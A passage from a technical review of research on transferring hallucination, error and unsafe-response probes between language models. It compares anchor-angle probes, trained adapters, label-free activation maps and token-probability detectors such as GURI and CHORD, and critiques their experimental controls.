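Predicting the correct option is different from detecting a model's errors, because the correct option is the same for every model. A successful transfer shows that both models' activations contain information about the answer in a similar form, but not that the probe can tell when a particular model will be wrong. In practice, a developer could skip the transfer by running the question through the source model and using the probe there.

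The transferred probe may mostly be detecting which option the target model is about to choose. Probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.999. These labels differ between models but overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of benchmark results and 60% in another. The overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result. On two-option TruthfulQA, the models were right only 69% of the time on average, and Llama-3.2-3B only 56%, so they must often have chosen differently.

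On two-option questions with balanced answers, a probe that detects only which option the model chose would have an AUROC for the correct option equal to the model's accuracy. The average accuracies were 0.69 on TruthfulQA, 0.87 on MMLU and 0.96 on SciQ, and the selected transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.96 and 0.99. The AUROCs rank the datasets in the same order as the accuracies but are somewhat higher, as expected if the probes also detect how strongly the model favors its choice.

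Other models' probes worked better where the target model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset. Llama-3.2-3B accounts for most of the poor result on two-option TruthfulQA. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.46 on it, even though its own probe did well. That probe was trained on hundreds of labeled examples, so it could use cues that don't affect the model's answers, perhaps including the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers. Other models may encode such cues differently.

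Bakker and Louizos also transferred correct-option probes among three sizes of Llama, using two-option questions from all of MMLU. They averaged over source probes trained on different amounts of data, without selecting among them.

| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
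| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe worked far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. The probe may have learned where a model represents its preferred option, rather than knowledge about the questions. That would explain the result, because the 70B model's preferred option is usually correct.

In the other direction, the 70B model's probe did no better than guessing on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes trained on large models depend on finer distinctions that a small model lacks or encodes differently. They also point out that a developer could build a probe on the 1B model and use it on the 70B model. This would save computing time but not labeling work, since the same answer key works for both models.

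When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt without retraining the probes, the AUROC of same-model probes for the correct option fell by 0.11 with raw activations and by 0.08 with angles. For the selected transferred probes, it changed by only 0.01. This fits the same explanation, since the same-model probes had presumably learned some cues specific to one model and one prompt, which the transferred probes could not use.

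A direct test would be to score the transferred probes only on questions that the target model answers incorrectly. On these questions, a probe that detects the chosen option would do much worse than guessing, while one that detects knowledge missing from the model's answer would still score above 0.5.

### Predicting whether the target's own work will be right

Only the mathematics task involves predicting whether the target model's own work will be correct. The safety labels also vary between models, because each model writes its own responses, but they describe what those responses contain.

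On the math test, among solutions that reached 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got 43% right and the other three models got 81% to 85%. Llama therefore failed many problems that the others solved, so a probe trained on one model had to predict considerably different labels on another. The probe's AUROC of 0.780 is the best evidence in these experiments that a frozen probe can predict errors in a model it wasn't trained on.

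However, the probe could do this by recognizing difficult problems, even though the models' labels differ. Suppose Llama fails every problem of medium difficulty or above, while Qwen fails only the hardest ones. Their labels differ on all the medium problems, but a single difficulty score ranks every failure above every success for both models.

The question-only probes of Ashuach and colleagues give some reason to suspect this, because they showed no own-model advantage on math. On competition problems that only one of the two models solved, using the model's own activations instead of the other's changed AUROC by only −0.011 to −0.004, averaged over layers. On grade-school problems, the other model's activations were often better. Whether a model solves a math problem seems to depend mainly on features of the problem that any model can represent.

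The timing of the signal suggests the same thing. A probe trained on the target model itself scored 0.813 after 64 tokens of the solution, 0.818 after 128 and 0.809 after 256. If the probe were tracking how well the solution was going, we might expect its score to rise as more of the solution appeared, although the comparison isn't exact because short solutions drop out at the later checkpoints.

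These findings don't rule out a shared signal of the model's own progress, because Bakker and Louizos's probes, unlike those of Ashuach and colleagues, read part of the solution. Scoring the transferred probes on problems that only one of the two models solved would help distinguish the two explanations.

The clearest failure also came from mathematics. Bakker and Louizos kept their four source models and applied the selected probe to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The AUROC was 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own angles reached 0.787, so the angles contained the information, but the rule learned from the other models did not capture it.

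Transferred probes predicted the correct option in GPT-OSS-20B's trivia answers with an average AUROC of 0.944, so its angles are compatible with other models' on at least this task. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, but they could not separate this from its other differences. Another possible cause is that they ran it with medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens may be preliminary reasoning, whereas the source models were writing out their solutions. If so, the probe was applied to a different kind of text as well as a different model.

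### Safety monitoring and false alarms

A safety monitor usually needs a cut-off that produces few false alarms, so Bakker and Louizos also measured how many positive cases each probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the negative ones. Positive cases are unsafe responses in the safety tasks and correct solutions in mathematics.

| Task | Target's own probe, raw activations | Target's own probe, angles | Selected transferred probe |
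|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.0% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 68.6% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics | 40.7% | 49.1% | 38.7% |

Guessing would catch 10%. The transferred probes kept 73% to 77% of the target's own angle probes' gain over guessing, compared with 81% to 90% by AUROC. About 10% of the models' Toxic-chat responses were unsafe, so out of 1,000 responses, the target's own angle probe would catch about 66 of the 100 unsafe ones and the transferred probe about 53, each with 90 false alarms. These figures also assume a cut-off set with labeled responses from the target.

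Transfer on BeaverTails depended heavily on the source model. A probe trained on Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing, while the reverse transfer scored 0.829. Selecting the source probe with validation data helped most on this dataset, raising the average from 0.811 to 0.864. But these estimates are imprecise, because only 2% to 12% of each model's responses were unsafe and the test sets had about 200 responses. At a 2% rate, a test set would contain about four unsafe responses.

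The problem was worse for newer models outside the original six. Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe responses to only 1% to 5% of the BeaverTails prompts, and one OLMo test set contained none. On Toxic-chat, which is more informative, the transferred probe almost matched OLMo's own angle probe (0.876 against 0.896) but fell well short of Gemma's (0.726 against 0.869). On GPT-OSS-20B, even the model's own probe reached only 0.731, and the transferred probe scored 0.669.

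### Do the models arrange the anchors alike?

Bakker and Louizos link their results to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on similar internal geometry. They tested the similarity more directly by giving an algorithm the angles between 600 anchors in one model and the angles between the same anchors, in shuffled order, in another. The algorithm had to match the anchors across the two models using only these angles, without any text or labels.

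The algorithm matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Probes transferred with this partly wrong matching had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the correct matching and 0.548 for random matching. Two models must therefore arrange the anchors in recognizably similar ways. A probe can also still work when many anchors are mismatched, perhaps because the algorithm often picks an anchor similar to the correct one.

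Half of the model pairs in this test came from the same family, and they account for much of the success. The average therefore greatly overstates the similarity between unrelated models, though that similarity is real. Between families, the algorithm matched 10.3% of the BeaverTails anchors and 5.3% of the Toxic-chat anchors. On Toxic-chat, transfer between families scored 0.688 with the recovered matching and 0.846 with the correct one.

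Some angle probes also degraded less than standard probes when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned a model to refuse unsafe requests, following Duan's procedure. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard probes that each read one layer lost 0.05 to 0.08 in AUROC, while an angle probe that joined six layers lost at most 0.012. It isn't clear that using angles caused the smaller loss, because angle probes that read one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.13, more than the standard probes in most cases. Joining the layers probably accounts for much of the difference. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, however, single-layer angle probes did improve on standard ones. The comparison had no raw-activation probe on the six joined layers, which would have separated the effect of using angles from the effect of joining layers.

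Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict, without labels, which transfers would fail. Agreement between two models' anchor angles was a poor predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.15 with transfer AUROC. The target model's accuracy was a much better predictor on trivia, but measuring it requires an answer key. Accuracy also would not have flagged GPT-OSS-20B, whose math probe failed although transfer to it worked well on trivia. A developer would therefore still need some labeled examples from the new model to check whether a transferred probe works on it.

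## Learning a map between models so that a detector can be shared

Measuring distances to anchors avoids translating between models. Researchers can instead learn a translation by fitting an adapter, either from one model to another or from each model into a shared space. An adapter can preserve more detail than a few hundred angles to anchors, but it has far more adjustable weights. The conclusions we can draw from its success depend on how researchers fit those weights, especially whether they use labels from the new model.

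### A shared detector with an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, trained a single hallucination detector, ACT-ViT, on three models at once. They wanted to avoid choosing one layer and token to probe, because the best choice varies between models. On questions about film roles, using Mistral-7B's best layer and token to probe Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave an AUROC about 0.07 lower than using the best choice for each of those models.

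ACT-ViT instead reads the activations from every layer and every token of the answer. These form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token, much like an image whose pixels hold thousands of values instead of three colors. Pooling first shrinks the grid to 8 rows and 100 columns by keeping the largest value of each coordinate in each block of neighboring cells. A linear adapter then multiplies the vector h in every cell by a matrix specific to the model:

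z = W h

For Mistral-7B, this shortens each vector from 4,096 numbers to, apparently, 128. A vision transformer, a network designed for images, then divides the grid into patches and combines them into one score. All the models share this transformer, called the backbone, and training adjusts it and the adapters together.

The design assumes that a linear map can roughly translate between models' coordinates, like the quarter turn in the two-coordinate example. The pooling step doesn't quite fit this assumption, because it takes the largest value of each coordinate, and rotating the coordinates first changes the result. An adapter that comes after the pooling can undo a reordering of the coordinates but can't fully undo a rotation.

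The training data came from five datasets: trivia, film roles, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) with and without supporting documents. Each of the 15 model-dataset pairs had 10,000 labeled answers, 2,000 of which were used to choose settings. The labels marked only whether an answer was correct, so "hallucination" here includes misclassifying a movie review.

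Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary linear probes at the best layer and token had an AUROC of 0.825. ACT-ViT reached 0.844 when trained separately on each combination and 0.855 when trained on all of them together. Bar-Shalom and colleagues take the improvement from joint training as a sign that models share a hallucination signal. But joint training also gave the detector four more datasets from the same model, which could explain the gain even if models share no signal. Training on all five datasets from one model would separate the two explanations.

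*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports later results for ACT-ViT, trained on one model at a time, which suggest that it does more than recognize hard questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, its AUROC on new questions was 0.85 overall and 0.79 when it only had to rank different answers to the same question. In the same tests, the overall AUROC was 0.02 to 0.06 higher when answers to the same question could appear in both training and test data, so some of the performance in tests that allow this overlap comes from familiarity with the questions.

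### How many labels the new model needs

Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe ACT-ViT as working "zero-shot" on new datasets and transferring to new models, but the two kinds of transfer need very different numbers of labels.

| Test | Labels from the tested model on this dataset | Labels from the tested model on other datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset, no fine-tuning | 0 | about 40,000 | Beat the best score based on token probabilities in 13 of 15 cases |
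| New dataset, adapter fine-tuned | 1,000 | about 40,000 | Beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000 labels (Mistral on HotpotQA) |
| New model, new adapter | 10,000 | 0 | Beat an ordinary probe in 13 of 15 cases |

A new model needs its own adapter, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues train adapters only with labels, so there is no result for a new model without labels.

In the new-dataset tests, Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out one combination of model and dataset and trained on the other 14. The training data therefore still included the other two models' labeled answers to the "new" dataset. HotpotQA was also only partly new, because the version with supporting documents remained in training for the same model. The token-probability baseline was fairly easy to beat too. The largest gain, 0.37, was on movie reviews with Mistral, where the baseline had reached only 0.57. An ordinary probe trained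 on the model's other four datasets and applied to the fifth would have been a harder test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues say that ordinary probes can't be used this way, but Kossen and colleagues did so with their entropy probes.

For the new-model tests, the backbone was trained on two models and frozen, and only an adapter was trained for the third. The average AUROC was 0.847. ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the same labels, with no data from other models, reached 0.844, so the frozen backbone added only about 0.003 when 10,000 labels were available. Most of the advantage over ordinary probes therefore seems to come from reading the whole grid.

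A borrowed backbone should help more when labels are scarce. The result with 1,000 labels suggests this, but that backbone had already been trained on the same model's answers to other datasets. These experiments don't show whether a borrowed backbone would help with a new model that has a few hundred labels, which would be the most useful case for a developer.

### Fitting a map without labels

It is also possible to fit a map without any labels, as Duan did to repair probes after fine-tuning. Suppose model A has a trained probe and model B is an unrelated new model. Researchers run the same prompts x through both models and find the matrix M and offset c that minimize the squared error

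Σ |M h_B(x) + c − h_A(x)|²

where h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two models' activations. They then apply A's probe to B's mapped activations:

p = sigmoid(w·(M h_B + c) + b)

This is much more demanding than the label-free adaptation in FacLens, which matched only the models' average features.

Applying A's probe w to the mapped activations M h_B is equivalent to applying a linear probe with weights Mᵀw directly to B's activations, because w·(M h_B) = (Mᵀw)·h_B. Since least squares fits each output of the map separately, fitting the whole map and then applying the probe gives the same result as training a linear function of B's activations to predict A's probe scores on the same prompts. If the transferred probe works, B's activations must contain linear information about whatever A's probe measures, but the two models could still differ in most other respects.

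The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. If the prompts come from the task itself, A's scores can substitute for labels. Fitting the map on other text, such as Sadeghi and Becker's neutral sentences, is therefore a stricter test.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, compared the two choices on tasks other than truth detection, using text embeddings from five models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. They trained a classifier on one model's embeddings and applied it unchanged to another's mapped embeddings. With maps fitted on the task's own texts, accuracy on topics, question types and sentiment usually fell by less than 3 percentage points. It fell further for some model pairs on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and is the task most like checking an answer against a document. Mistral's classifier dropped from 87.9% to 78.5%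 on MNLI when applied to Qwen's embeddings.

Maps fitted only on Wikipedia and movie reviews did considerably worse. Accuracy on news topics was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for the classifier on its original model. On question types it was 58% to 66%, compared with 95% to 97%, so the maps kept only 52% to 61% of the above-chance accuracy. Adding 128 texts from the task raised accuracy on question types to 81% to 87%. These results suggest that a map can miss details that a particular classifier depends on, although Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task.

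### Confidence and the last layers

Gorbett and Jana did not test truth or hallucination detection. Their only test of confidence used the energy score of a classifier's outputs, or logits:

E = −ln Σ exp(logit_k)

A low energy score means high confidence. The score was tested on how well it separated texts in the classifier's own dataset from texts in a different one. On encyclopedia topics, the AUROC was about 0.97 to 0.99 with or without the map. On question types, mapping lowered it from 0.921 to 0.766 for one pair of models and raised it from 0.738 to 0.916 for another. The AUROC was unstable even without a map. The classifier on OpenAI's own embeddings scored 0.738 in one comparison and 0.954 in another. Recognizing unfamiliar text is also a different task from predicting a wrong answer, so these results are weak evidence about uncertainty probes.

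Gorbett and Jana also mapped Qwen2.5-7B's final activations into Llama-3-8B's space and used Llama's output layer to generate the words. This hybrid answered 68 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 70 for Qwen and 58 for Llama. The map evidently preserved Qwen's choice of answer. Similarly, probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly in Bakker and Louizos's tests. Hybrids of larger models wrote good text mainly when the two models split text into tokens similarly, and the correlation between token agreement and text quality was 0.90.

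When Gorbett and Jana mapped earlier layers instead, the hybrids answered no questions correctly. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. But they apparently sent the mapped activations straight to the output layer, which was trained on final-layer activations and would probably fail on Llama's own middle-layer activations too. The result therefore doesn't rule out a linear map between middle layers. A truth probe trained on A's middle layers would avoid this problem because it would receive the kind of activation it was trained on.

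### Maps that combine several layers

Matching one layer of A with one layer of B is itself a guess. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the map combine layers. To reconstruct layer i of A, it takes a weighted average of B's activations at all of B's layers j:

mixture(i) = Σ α(i, j) h_B(j)

The weights α(i, j) add up to 1 across B's layers and depend on the prompt. A matrix and a small neural network, the same for all layers, then convert the mixture into A's coordinates. Sudakov and colleagues trained these maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, minimizing squared error on about 1,000 general instructions without labels. The largest weights were usually on layers at a similar relative depth, but the mixture for each layer of A combined several neighboring layers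 of B.

They then tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly. The table gives the AUROC of A's frozen probe on B's mapped activations.

| Map | Equal number of layers | B has more layers | B has fewer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| One layer at the same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

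Combining layers helped, but by less than 0.04. The poor results for linear regression don't show that the relationship between models is nonlinear, because each regression had about 1,000 activations to fit a map with thousands of inputs, so many different maps would fit the training data perfectly. Mapping Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-2-2B with linear regression gave a mean squared error of 508 on new prompts, compared with about 8 for the map that combines layers. Removing the small neural network, which makes the conversion between coordinates purely linear, did no obvious harm to the probes. This simpler version had the highest AUROC on 11 of the 42 pairs, compared with 9 for the full version.

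The comparison doesn't include the scores of B's own probes, so an AUROC below 0.70 is hard to judge. As a rough guide, Ashuach and colleagues' same-model question probes scored about 0.75 to 0.80, though with different models and datasets. Results varied widely between model pairs, and Gemma-2-2B's probe scored only 0.57 to 0.64 on the other six models.

The maps were better at preserving the general content of a prompt. The activation closest to a mapped one belonged to the same prompt more than 80% of the time. The difference may come from the squared error, which gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If a correctness signal accounts for 1% of the variance, losing it completely would increase the error by only 1% of the total variance.

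Labels can also enter through the choice of which layer to probe. Sudakov and colleagues repeated the test with the map and probes still frozen, but they used labeled validation data to choose among A's layers, so the result was no longer label-free. This raised the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.647 with Llama-3.1-8B mapped to Qwen2.5-1.5B by relative depth.

### What a successful adapter can prove

An adapter trained with labels can create agreement between two models that wasn't there before. Suppose model A's truth probe has w = (1, 0), and a third model, C, places long sentences at (0, 1) and short ones at (0, −1), with no information about truth. If we train an adapter on C with the labels "long" and "short," it can learn the quarter turn that moves long sentences to (1, 0). A's truth probe then identifies long sentences perfectly. This doesn't show that truth in A and length in C are the same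 concept, yet the same procedure is used to move a detector to a new model.

An ACT-ViT adapter has enough weights to learn a new detector for the new model. Its matrix from 4,096 to 128 numbers has about 524,000 weights, enough for 128 separate linear probes. The frozen backbone limits how the detector can use those probes, but the adapter could pass the new detector's result through coordinates to which the backbone already responds. Bar-Shalom and colleagues raise a similar concern about nonlinear probes, which can be so flexible that it is unclear whether the structure is in the activations or in the probe.

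Researchers met the same problem in model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained map. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks could still reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the trained map produced activations that differed from those the second network normally receives but happened to give similar results. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) helps explain why stitching can mislead. It gives an upper bound on the error after stitching that depends on how similarly the two models arrange the same inputs. Models with similar arrangements therefore stitch well, but a low error after stitching doesn't imply that the arrangements are similar.

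Maps fitted without labels avoid this problem but have a different one when the probe predicts a model's own errors. A perfect map would turn B's activations into A's, so A's probe would give the same scores as on A, which predict A's errors and contain no separate information about B's. In the earlier example with 100 questions, each model failed 30, and 24 of those failures were shared. If A's probe detected A's errors perfectly, a perfect map would give it an AUROC of 0.86 for B's errors. On the 12 questions that only one model answered correctly, the AUROC would be 0, because the probe would flag exactly the six that B got right.

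Maps are imperfect in practice, and they may carry B's own uncertainty into the direction that A uses for uncertainty. An overall AUROC can't show whether this happens. It's unclear whether it happened in the trivia experiments of Sudakov and colleagues, especially since their probes read only the question. The problem doesn't arise when a probe predicts whether a given statement is true, because the answer is the same for every model.

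### Controls for a trained adapter

The most direct way to check whether an adapter translates between models, rather than having merely learned to detect trivia errors, is to test it on a held-out task. Researchers could train a new model's adapter with labels for trivia, freeze it, and test the detector on film roles. If the adapter translates between models, it should carry over the backbone's ability to detect errors on film roles. An ordinary probe trained on the same trivia labels may also work on film roles to some extent, so it is the right baseline.

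To test how much the original models' labels contributed, one can shuffle them, train the backbone on the shuffled labels, freeze it, and then train the adapter on the new model's real labels. If this works as well as the real backbone, the original models' labels added nothing. Shuffling the new model's labels instead would be uninformative, since any detector trained on them should score about 0.5 on new examples. The small gap between 0.847 and 0.844 suggests that the original models' labels added little when the new model had 10,000 labels of its own.

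Limiting the adapter's rank, the number of independent directions it can pass on, doesn't help much when the adapter serves only one task. A new probe needs only one direction, and even a pure rotation can turn any direction into any other. The limit is more informative when one adapter has to serve many tasks. An adapter with five directions can't hold separate probes for 20 unrelated tasks, so if it worked well on all of them, including some not used to train it, that would be much harder to explain without shared structure.

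For maps fitted without labels, researchers can repeat Duan's test with mismatched activations. A map that still works isn't relying on a correspondence between the models. Researchers also need a text-only baseline, because two models that read the same sentence receive the same words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides one for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes by training a classifier on the wording of one set of statements and testing it on another. In one such test, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, while the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99. Those probes were not transferred between models, but the same baseline would work for a mapped probe.

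## Detectors that use output probabilities or relations instead of hidden activations

Adapters have to translate between models because the same coordinate can mean something different in each one. Output probabilities don't need translating, since a probability of 0.9 for the token "Canberra" means the same thing in any language model. A detector that uses only these probabilities can therefore run on a new model unchanged, although it may still do badly if the new model's errors look different. CHORD still uses hidden activations, but it relies partly on how different parts of them compare with one another.

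### Plain confidence as the baseline

The simplest detector of this kind requires no training. It uses the average or minimum of the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens in its answer as a confidence score. Suppose a model answers "The capital is Sydney" and assigns the four words probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.40. The average is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.40. A common variant, perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so higher values mean less confidence. In this example it is about 1.27.

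These scores are not very good. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.67 across the three models and three datasets used to test GURI, described below. But they can be computed for any model whose token probabilities are available, so a transferred detector is worth using only if it beats these scores, not just chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

### Probabilities without the words

Plain confidence ignores the tokens that the model considered but did not choose. If the chosen token had a probability of 0.5, the other half might belong to a single rival or to hundreds of unlikely tokens, and these suggest different kinds of uncertainty. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, built a detector called LOS-Net that uses this information. (Several of them also worked on ACT-ViT.)

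At each step of an answer, LOS-Net sorts the probabilities of all possible next tokens and keeps the largest (1,000 in the original experiments), along with the probability and rank of the token the model chose. It discards the tokens' identities, so it can accept input from models with different vocabularies. A transformer with about a million weights then turns the whole sequence into a score.

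On the models it was trained on, LOS-Net did better than plain confidence in all six combinations of two models and three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.95. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied it to another model's answers without further training, it was better than guessing but no better than simple probability scores. After ten passes through labeled answers from the new model, it beat the best untrained score in 15 of 18 cases and a new LOS-Net trained for the same ten passes in 16 of 18. LOS-Net normally trains for more than 300 passes, so these results show that the transferred weights help early in training, but not that they improve the final result.

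LOS-Net transferred much better on a different task, detecting whether a book excerpt was in a model's training data. In 10 of 12 cases, it beat the other methods that don't need a reference model, without fine-tuning. Transfer may be easier here because the labels were apparently the same for every model, whereas in hallucination detection they depend on which questions each model gets wrong.

### Adding the identities of the tokens

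In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) developed GURI, which uses the tokens as well as their probabilities, because the probabilities can be the same whether a model is unsure of a fact or only of the wording. For example, after writing "The capital of Australia is," a model that gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each is unsure of the fact, while one that gives the same probabilities to "Canberra" and "the," as in "the city of Canberra," may be unsure only of the wording. LOS-Net receives the same numbers in both cases.

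At each step, GURI takes the ten most likely tokens and the token that the model chose, along with their log probabilities. Because models split text into tokens differently, GURI converts each token back into text and splits it again with one fixed tokenizer, from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Every entry in that tokenizer's vocabulary has its own vector of 3,072 random numbers, which Goldshtein and colleagues drew once and never changed. To get a token's code, GURI averages the vectors for its pieces and rescales the result to length 1.

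The codes are random vectors in 3,072 dimensions. Such vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so a network can easily tell them apart, but they contain no information about meaning. The code for "big" is no closer to the code for "huge" than to the code for "small." The important property for transfer is that "Sydney" has the same code whichever model proposed it.

A small neural network combines each candidate token's code and log probability into a single number, and a second network does the same for the chosen token. A transformer like the one in LOS-Net takes these numbers for the whole answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Training on about 8,000 labeled answers adjusts everything except the codes. To use GURI on a new model, a developer records that model's candidate tokens and probabilities, looks up the codes in the same table, and runs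 the trained networks unchanged. This requires no adapter and no labels from the new model.

### GURI on new models

The tests used Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B. The models answered questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA from memory, and questions from Natural Questions with a supporting document. Changing the model but not the dataset gives six possible transfers per dataset, or 18 in total. The table averages the AUROCs that Goldshtein and colleagues report for these transfers.

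| Dataset | Target's plain confidence | Transferred LOS-Net | Transferred GURI | GURI trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.717 | 0.807 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.559 | 0.546 | 0.681 | 0.754 |

Transferred GURI beat the target model's plain confidence in 17 of the 18 transfers, while transferred LOS-Net did so in only 7. On average, transferred GURI kept 64% of the above-chance performance it had when trained on the target model, and LOS-Net kept 30%. So token identities help a lot with transfer, but a developer with labels from the target model would still do much better by training on them.

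GURI failed only in the transfer from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, where it scored 0.497, compared with 0.609 for Llama's plain confidence. It scored 0.689 in the reverse direction and 0.731 from Ministral to Llama on TriviaQA. Goldshtein and colleagues ruled out missing codes as the cause of the failure but did not find what caused it.

GURI's advantage over plain confidence disappeared when both the model and the dataset changed. Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, GURI's AUROC averaged 0.733 when only the dataset changed and 0.621 when both did, compared with 0.623 for plain confidence and 0.572 for LOS-Net. When one dataset supplied documents and the other did not, GURI fell to 0.510 on new models, below plain confidence at 0.591. A developer who wants to use GURI on a new model therefore needs labeled answers to similar questions, but those answers can come from a different model.

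The plain confidence scores could probably have been better. The models had to write exactly 100 tokens for every question, so the scores also covered whatever came after the answer. But Goldshtein and colleagues used labeled answers from each target to choose the best of six versions of the score, which gave the baseline an advantage that the transferred detectors did not have.

### What GURI might be detecting

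GURI reads tokens, so it has access to the wording of the answer as well as the model's uncertainty. The researchers' software labeled an answer correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the 100 tokens, so a refusal normally counted as an error. A detector could therefore do well on any model by recognizing phrases such as "I don't have information about," without measuring how uncertain the model was.

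GURI may still get some of its performance from wording, even though it did just as well when Goldshtein and colleagues retrained it with only the codes of the alternatives to the chosen tokens. Those alternatives also reveal much of the wording. Where a model writes "cannot," for example, the other candidates probably include "can't" and "don't." With only the chosen tokens' codes, GURI did 0.5 to 3 AUROC points worse, though still better than LOS-Net. Training a text-only baseline on the words of the same answers would show how much of GURI's performance comes from wording.

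GURI also probably doesn't often recognize competing facts, as in the example of Canberra and Sydney. Random codes don't show that two names are both cities, so GURI would have to learn about each name separately, and most names are rare in 8,000 answers. Vectors that place related words close together should help, but when the researchers replaced the random codes with Phi-4-mini's own word vectors, GURI did slightly worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison is not exact, because the two kinds of vector were scaled differently. Still, GURI may well rely mostly on common tokens, such as "the," "not" and punctuation.

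### CHORD's graph of activations

*CHORD* describes a detector that compares different parts of a model's activations with each other on a single question and answer. The detector takes activation vectors from several layers at several answer tokens. It stretches each vector to a common width by spacing its coordinates evenly and filling the gaps with zeros, then cuts it into equal blocks.

Each combination of layer, token and block is a node in a graph, and an edge joins each pair of nodes. Each edge records how far apart its two nodes are in layer, token and block, and how similar their contents are, measured by cosine similarity and distance. An attention network passes information along the edges, combines all the nodes into one vector, and estimates the probability that the answer is truthful.

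CHORD learns from the labeled answers of several source models. At each step, training sets aside one source model, tries updates on the others, and favors updates that also help on the model set aside. This form of meta-learning is meant to discourage rules that work only in one model's coordinates.

Comparing parts of an activation does not fully avoid the coordinate problem, because a rotation preserves the distance between two whole activations but can change the distances between their corresponding blocks. For example, suppose each activation has two coordinates and each coordinate is a block. Tokens at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart and differ only in the first block. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees moves the tokens to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), where they are still 2 apart but differ by about 1.41 in each block. CHORD's nodes also contain the coordinates themselves.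 Unlike the angles to anchors, CHORD's inputs are not mathematically guaranteed to stay the same when a model's activations rotate.

A simpler experiment in the same work makes it harder to say why CHORD transfers. Classifiers trained on plain averages of one model's activations scored only 0.47–0.52 on another model. Weighting the averages by the distances between tokens raised the scores to 0.62–0.67, and weights that also reflected layers and blocks raised them to 0.69–0.73. *CHORD* presents this as evidence that relations transfer. But a weighted average is still in the model's own coordinates, so a rotation should harm it as much as a plain average, and it isn't clear why the weights helped so much.

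### New families and new sizes

The main test of CHORD used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. CHORD was trained on two families and tested on answers from the third, with each family left out in turn. Training and testing used the same seven benchmarks, which covered question answering, math, programming and software tool use.

CHORD's AUROC averaged 0.804, and it beat every other method on all 56 combinations of target model and benchmark. The best method that needed no training was InterrogateLLM, which averaged 0.715. It has a model reconstruct the question from its answer and compares the result with the original. Semantic entropy came next at about 0.70, and perplexity averaged about 0.65. Four standard trained detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and semantic entropy probes, averaged only 0.50 to 0.52. CHORD's lead over InterrogateLLM was largest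 on tool use (0.856 against 0.742) and smallest on programming (0.734 against 0.694).

Both main parts of CHORD contributed to its performance. Its average fell to 0.708 without the attention network that uses the edges, and to 0.727 with ordinary training instead of meta-learning. Each change alone removed most or all of its lead over InterrogateLLM.

The main comparison does not include a CHORD detector trained on the target model, so we can't tell how much of the same-model performance was kept after transfer. CHORD might also have learned which kinds of question are hard for every model, since the source models had answered questions from the same benchmarks. The untrained methods could not learn this from other models' mistakes. The tests also never changed both the model and the benchmark at once, the condition under which GURI lost its advantage.

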